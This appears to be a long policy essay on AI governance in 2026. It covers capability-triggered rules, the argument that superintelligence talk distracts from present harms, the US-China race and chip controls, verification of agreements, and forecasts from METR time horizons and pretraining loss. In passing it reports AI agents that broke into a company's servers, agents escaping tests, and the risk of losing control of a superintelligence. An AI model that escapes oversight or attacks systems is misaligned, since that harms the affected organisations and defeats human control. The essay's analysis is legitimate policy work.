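The two sides have nevertheless moved close to agreement. In 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*, arguing that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", and their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team endorses compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The two sides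 still disagree mainly about whether governments know enough to block or delay a model.

Two of the most important pieces of evidence from 2026 support Casper and colleagues. METR's investigators could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access, for six days and on its own terms. In the autumn METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Ball, it found that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Sceptics complained that Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that outsiders couldn't check the result, and others thought the company's spending on computing power might explain it. A legal duty to give an independent body the full data would help to settle that argument without stopping Anthropic from building anything. It would also let a government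 learn sooner what it hoped to learn by waiting.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed rules that would tighten when AI reached stated abilities, which would be a compromise between regulating early and waiting. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to protect the weights from theft and block such requests before releasing it. Companies have made similar voluntary commitments for several years, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about how AI will develop can support the same law.

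The protection comes in time only if the legislature sets the trigger low enough. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, that scores double every eight months, and that developers need a year to put the precautions in place. Scores double one and a half times in a year, so the trigger has to be about 35. If scores start doubling every four months, they double three times in a year, and the trigger has to be 12.5. A trigger left at 35 would then give only six months' warning. If METR is right about Anthropic, developers can roughly double their pace within a year or two. A cautious legislature would set the trigger low, but then the rule would take effect while the danger was still speculative, and people who favour waiting object to exactly that.

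Somebody also has to decide that a model has reached the trigger. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. That warning was useful, but Anthropic wrote the definition, takes the measurements and can change the policy, while its investors want it to keep going. A law could give the decision to a regulator, who would need as much access to the company's data as the company has.

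Like Amodei's lists, triggers cover only the abilities that someone thought to include. In early December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* warned that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had considered in advance. US agencies and technology companies had already urged a rapid move to new encryption because of recent advances in breaking the old kind. General duties to report incidents and unexpected test results would catch some unforeseen abilities, and a regulator with the power to add triggers could act on them without waiting for Congress.

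Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it wouldn't work for superintelligence arriving in 2027, and equally bad if it wouldn't work for a later arrival. Rules that take effect when a model reaches a set threshold can work in both cases, but only if the government has set up an agency to run them by then, and Congress hasn't created one.

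## The objection that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

AI already helps decide who gets a job interview and whom the police watch, and companies have trained it on artists' work without paying the artists. Many people who study these harms think politicians should stop discussing superintelligence. They see it as a marketing idea that takes attention from people who need help now.

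AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* sets out the objection at length. AI companies keep saying that AGI is close, which brings in investment and makes their growth look inevitable. This gives governments an excuse to leave today's AI alone. AGI also becomes an answer to every complaint. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for example, played down data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway. In AI Now's view, warnings of extinction make this worse, because they also present flawed products as all-powerful.

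Ordinary hype ends when a product fails to do what its makers promised. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI hype can't easily end this way because AGI has no agreed definition, list of uses or arrival date. Investors can keep hoping, and the hype pushes aside concerns such as algorithmic bias, environmental damage and lost jobs.

The objection is at least three years old. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out that the voluntary commitments the White House had recently negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman had also told the Senate that the licences he proposed were not meant to address what current models could do, and had brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

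Critics claim that AGI is an empty idea, that companies profit from it, and that it crowds out other policies. The first claim depends on what the term means and what machines can do, the second is about money, and the third is about how voters and legislatures behave. A critic could easily be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Whether the idea is empty

The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Critics of AGI can easily show that people use the term loosely. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, discusses an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, went through half a dozen definitions. They ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs,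 a definition that Salvaggio says could describe a calculator. In February 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived, and Salvaggio (2026) disputed the claim in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

But a loosely defined word can still refer to something important. People disagree about how to define poverty, but governments still measure it and try to reduce it. The frontier laws described earlier don't use the term AGI, because they rely on counts of computing operations, deaths and dollars. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a ban on superintelligence, as a later section explains.

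Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects instead that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence because they are many technical innovations away from it. That may be true, but it is hard to combine with the claim that the idea is empty, since nobody can say how far away something is without some notion of what it is. Some of the sceptics' evidence also looks weaker now. AI Now cited scholars who thought language models could only reflect and remix what people had already made, which is difficult to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked out with Anthropic's Claude model in November 2026.

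Past forecasts should make both sides cautious. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount that the historian Henry Adams, seeing coal production keep doubling, predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have misjudged trends too. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini think believers in AGI have the heavier burden of proof, because they must assume both that machine intelligence is possible and that technical progress will keep accelerating.

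They add that the belief that AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, since companies and states that hold it will race to build AGI first. If so, governments have a reason to take the subject seriously even if they doubt the forecasts, because the race is a choice and they can regulate it.

### Whether companies profit from it

AI companies gain when investors believe in AGI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for government regulation. He doesn't conclude that AI is harmless.

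It is less clear that companies gain from talk of extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues test the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the increase, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings.

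Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though they may still be wrong.

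Even if every warning about superintelligence came from someone with shares in an AI company, the warnings could still be true. But the profit motive is a good reason to have outsiders test the companies' models and to keep companies from writing their own rules, a problem covered earlier under regulatory capture.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

If talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, people who have just read about it should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

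Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

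The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
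| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the fall. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

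I wouldn't be surprised if a longer exposure had a different effect, since these participants saw only five headlines.

Rating scales also let people report more worry about everything, whereas a legislature has to choose what to debate. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures too, which are closer to a real choice, but they used the ratings to test for distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

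Talk of extinction may also draw little public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, but that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What legislatures did

Legislatures that took up catastrophic risk have also passed laws on present harms. The table gives examples, not a full count.

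| Legislature | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Laws on deepfakes (2024) and companion chatbots (2025) |
| New York | RAISE Act | Laws on companion chatbots and on prices set by algorithms (2025) |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Laws against discriminatory AI in employment (2024) and AI therapy (2025) |
| European Union | AI Act's rules for the most capable models | The same act's bans on social scoring and most emotion recognition at work |
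| US Congress | None | Take It Down Act (2025), on sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes |

Swoboda and colleagues note that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. A year later he signed SB 53, and two weeks after that he vetoed a strict bill on children's chatbots and another on automated decisions at work. He objected that the two bills were too broad, much as he had objected to the design of SB 1047, though a critic could say that SB 53 crowded them out. Bills on present harms also fail where no frontier law competes with them. Virginia had no such law in March 2025, when Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill against discrimination by AI, saying it would hurt jobs and investment.

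Advisers to state governments have mostly ignored superintelligence, so it has probably not distracted them from present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the relevant research papers. AI pursuing its own goals, or otherwise conflicting with human values, came up in none of the reports but 48% of the papers.

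Counting laws is still a weak test. A legislature with many staff and a strong interest in AI will probably pass more AI laws of every kind, which could hide some crowding out. A better test would compare each legislature's work before and after it took up catastrophic risk, including its spending on enforcement.

Britain's experience partly supports the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious security risks, not bias or free speech. But the new priorities also included a present harm, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

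O'Shaughnessy's worry about who gets heard has held up better. He warned that treating AI as a security matter would move decisions to places such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have little access. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, was between the president and six technology executives.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

The two causes have already helped each other in Congress. The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025, would have affected laws on deepfakes as well as frontier safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, was concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy. Her success left California free to enact SB 53 that September.

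Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about superintelligence either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of risk that worried them most over the next five years. The most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

Some measures could serve both concerns, depending on how lawmakers write them:

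- **Incident reporting** could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as an agent that escapes a test. SB 53 mostly covers the second kind, so regulators would need a broader definition to learn about both from one system.
- **Audits** need independent experts with access to company data, whatever the danger. But an auditor can check a frontier model at its developer, while bias in hiring often depends on how an employer uses the software.
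- **Liability** gives companies a reason to prevent harms that a court can trace and price, such as a wrongful death. As explained earlier, it works less well for the worst catastrophes.

The Hugging Face attack shows why sharply dividing present from future harms can be unhelpful. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, agents broke into a real company's servers, and Amodei said smaller incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Better reporting and outside access would have been useful even to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

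Time and money are still limited. A committee that spends its only free week on frontier models can't spend it on children's safety, and an agency can't use the same salary to hire both a biologist and a discrimination lawyer. Technical requirements can also compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, a step that might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

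The conflict is more serious when a measure against catastrophe makes a present harm worse. An antitrust waiver could help companies slow AI development together, but it could strengthen their hold on the market. Monitoring users for signs of a biological attack could expose their private conversations. Restricting the release of model weights might keep a dangerous system from criminals but leave small firms dependent on a few large suppliers. Lawmakers can reduce these harms by limiting waivers to cooperation on safety, restricting what data monitors may keep, and applying release restrictions only to models that fail a test for a specific danger.

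## The argument that restraint would hand the lead to China

President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI down is China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow its pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", a remark quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

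### The argument at its strongest

A country with much better AI than its rivals might design better weapons, break into their computers and do research faster than they could. If AI also speeds up AI research, a short lead could become permanent. If China keeps going whatever the United States does, American rules would not prevent superintelligence and would only make an authoritarian government more likely to build it first. The two countries face the same problem as competing companies, except that no government has the power to make both slow down.

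Trump gives other reasons too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He says that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson is less absolute and accepts "some guardrails".

Even Amodei accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

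The argument works only if the American lead is small, the rules would use up much of it, and Chinese developers would keep their pace while the Americans slowed down. It also requires that whoever builds the technology first can control it.

### How large the lead is

Trump said in late September that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most published estimates are smaller. The estimates below come from the research group Epoch AI, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers.

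| Who estimated it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and best open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Closed frontier models and leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
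| Mozilla | Closed and open-weight models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Closed models and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of these figures compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, though most of the best open models are Chinese. The gap also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka finds the first closed model to reach the best open model's score and counts the days since its release. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the following 29 days. An earlier version, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

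All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. American developers often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A lead of seven months for public models and nine in total seems a fair central guess. If Trump is right that the lead is longer, his case against slowing down gets weaker, because the United States could delay for longer and still be ahead.

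### What a rule would cost

The cost of regulation depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimates the burden of laws like California's SB 53. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, while training the next large model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies thought the burden, including staff time and delay, would be nearer 1% of training costs. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.

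The essay put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, worth one to two years of progress. If a 2% burden cut that advantage to 9.8 to one, the United States would lose about three to six days of its lead. Laws on how hospitals, schools and small businesses use AI could hurt its position more, because China is strongest at putting AI to use.

The 2026 proposals would cause longer delays. Eli Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is at least half of a seven-month lead over China. A one-year pause would be longer than the entire lead.

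A rule that halved every American developer's computing power would shorten the American lead over China by only about three months, if the past relation between computing power and progress holds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months.

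### When the lead would run out

Suppose the United States leads by *m* months, a rule delays its developers by *d* months, and chip controls delay Chinese developers by *c* months over the same period. The remaining lead is *m* − *d* + *c*, which reaches zero when *d* = *m* + *c*. The table uses a lead of seven months and an illustrative three-month delay from chip controls.

| Delay from the rule | Lead left without new controls | Lead left with controls |
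|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | None | 3 months |
| 10 months | China leads by 3 months | None |

With Raschka's gap of about three months instead of seven, a four-month delay would already put China ahead unless controls made up the difference.

A permanent rule reduces the lead more than a single delay does. If it slowed American developers by four months every year, a seven-month lead would be gone in 21 months. If controls also slowed Chinese developers by three months every year, the lead would shrink by only one month a year and last seven years. The effect on the lead therefore depends mostly on how well the controls work and for how long.

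### Whether chip controls can preserve the lead

Chip controls seem to have worked where governments have enforced them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's.

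But Chinese companies have obtained American chips in several ways:

- They bought more than a million graphics cards in 2026, mostly a product for gaming and design, that fall just below the limits in the export rules.
- Smugglers moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with the labels peeled off and replaced.
- They rented chips in other countries, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so that they could train a model there and fly home with it.

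80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. That dependence gives Washington a lot of room to tighten the rules. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that new American limits on renting chips had apparently delayed releases by the Chinese developer Zhipu, and that the gap between American and Chinese AI might grow to nine months.

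Some people who make the race argument have also wanted to sell China more chips. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", but as Trump's AI adviser he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. In January the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips. Sellers argue that this keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The sales also give those developers computing power now, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts.

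Controls won't work for ever. The Astral Codex Ten essay says Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is moving its software to Huawei chips, though Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that it is of little use to a developer without chips.

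Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a serious weakness in the plan to get further ahead first and regulate later, because without a number, a government can always say it isn't far enough ahead.

### Whether Chinese developers would keep their pace

Much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China's commerce ministry calls the American complaints groundless and says many AI companies use distillation.

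IFP estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about six and a half months. They also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and by adopting methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk concludes that without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be fewer new models to copy. If *f* is the share of an American delay that also delays Chinese developers, the remaining lead is *m* + *c* − (1 − *f*)*d*. With *f* at one half and no new controls, a seven-month lead lasts until the rule has delayed American developers by 14 months instead of seven. A rule that delayed only public releases might not reduce the lead, since American companies could keep improving their models in private while Chinese companies waited for new models to copy.

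Overtaking would also be harder than catching up. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could close the gap but would rarely produce a better model.

I would not put much weight on any one value of *f*. IFP's estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments, and Chinese researchers have made important discoveries about efficiency. There is also a conflict between two American policies, blocking distillation and slowing development. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If those defences last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would have to learn to work without American models, so an American slowdown would hold them back less.

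### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that China's leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. Their plan is to stay a year or two behind the best American models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If they expected a self-improving system to decide who wins, that gap would terrify them. Some Chinese companies do pursue AGI, including DeepSeek, whose head, Liang Wenfeng, has sought it since ChatGPT appeared. The government could quickly adopt the same goal.

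Chinese officials talk about both the risks of AI and rivalry with the United States. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said AI must remain "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. But officials objected to Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's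 AI development*, 2026).

China also regulates AI at home, in some ways more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content. If their services can influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. A government framework published that month lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, though it is guidance, not law. These rules show that Beijing is willing to place some burden on its companies, but mainly to control what people see. The 2023 rules don't cover research that a company keeps from the public, so they wouldn't restrain a secret attempt at superintelligence.

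A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models how two rivals would behave. Both pause if they fear disaster enough, and both race if the prize looks large enough. In one of the cases in between, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. In the model, that case ends if the follower comes to fear a disaster more, but not if its chip supply is cut. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that evidence about accidents could matter as much to Beijing as export controls. They also suggest that it is risky for a president to say "whoever wins AI, wins", because a rival who believes it has more reason to race.

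### What a verified agreement would need

Neither the United States nor China would slow down for long without a way to check that the other had too. Opponents of the July 2026 staff letter, which asked for tools to pace AI development, say no such check is possible. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that satellites can't observe AI progress and inspectors couldn't police companies in an authoritarian state, so an agreement would slow only the United States. The letter's signatories agree that the tools don't exist yet, which is why they want governments to develop them.

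An agreement would need at least three kinds of check.

Very few factories make advanced chips, so governments could record each chip when it is made and track where it goes. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, or 8,000 for a year, at 40% of their rated speed. It is hard to hide 32,000 chips but easier to hide 8,000, and nobody has a full list of the smuggled chips and graphics cards already in China.

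Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, power lines and cooling. But inspectors would have to go inside to compare the chips with the register, and both governments would worry about spies.

A data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring training by having chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and they would repeat a few steps to check whether their results matched the saved copies.

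No two rival states have tried anything like the third check on frontier models. Someone would have to show that the chips resist tampering and that inspectors can do their work without learning trade secrets. Newer training methods make the check harder, because developers now use much of their computing power to have models attempt problems repeatedly, which resembles ordinary use.

Arms control is a partial guide to what an agreement with China could cover. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause, which he thinks unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. A lower level is a "speed limit" on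 recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American and Soviet agreements to limit missiles. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles, because satellites can count silos but no instrument measures how fast a model is improving itself. A limit on chips or electricity would be easier to check, though developers could get round it by using them more efficiently.

### Talks in autumn 2026

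American and Chinese officials met in New York before Xi's state visit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the summit, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

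The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the two presidents did not agree to any limit on AI development, and Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also didn't want to share American technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

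Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to chips. One precedent is the United States and the Soviet Union negotiating limits on missiles while keeping technology from each other. Amodei wants the same combination, and his November essay praises the incident channel while insisting on export controls. Beijing may still ask for chips as one condition of a real slowdown.

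The United Nations has had even less effect on the race. The Security Council heard Altman and Amodei in September, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel can summarise evidence for governments but cannot inspect data centres.

### If nobody can control it

Supporters of a ban reply that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh its industry, alliances and armed forces. If this is right, an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one, and the race argument fails however small the lead is.

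Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully a developer trains the system, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, it matters a great deal who builds such a system first. Systems well short of superintelligence could also give a country a military advantage while people still controlled them.

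This is a good answer, but it supports a careful leader better than a hurried one. Suppose a careful American developer had a 10% chance of losing control and a hurried Chinese one had a 30% chance. It would be much safer for the American developer to arrive first. If hurrying raised the American risk to 30% as well, arriving first would no longer make a loss of control less likely, though it would still decide who held the power if the winner kept control. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both figures close to 100%, in which case it makes no difference who wins.

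## How soon: the forecasts behind the urgency

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about the technology, but they also define its arrival differently, and some have money at stake. The dates matter to a legislature because a law takes time to write and put into force, and it can do little about a system built before it takes effect.

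### Extending the trend in task length

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The agent's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

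METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

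An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent has even odds of completing. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it doubled about every 5.3 months. If it kept doubling at that rate from 12 hours, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in October 2027.

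That date is much less precise than it looks. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Starting from 5 hours moves the date to May 2028, and starting from 66 moves it to September 2026, which has already passed. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The latest model on its chart is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, so the chart can't settle arguments about this autumn's models.

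Smaller statistical choices matter less. In March, METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

The bigger weakness is that METR needs tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score, whereas much real work depends on other people, background knowledge or working out what the goal is. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a standard automated test. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to people citing METR's original study as proof that AGI would come within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

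### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of trend, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

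OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links seemingly modest gains like this one to large changes in what models can do. It says GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was at 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.70 to 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

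*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would need five or six months to reduce loss from 0.76 to the range Pachocki describes, compared with roughly three years at the old rate.

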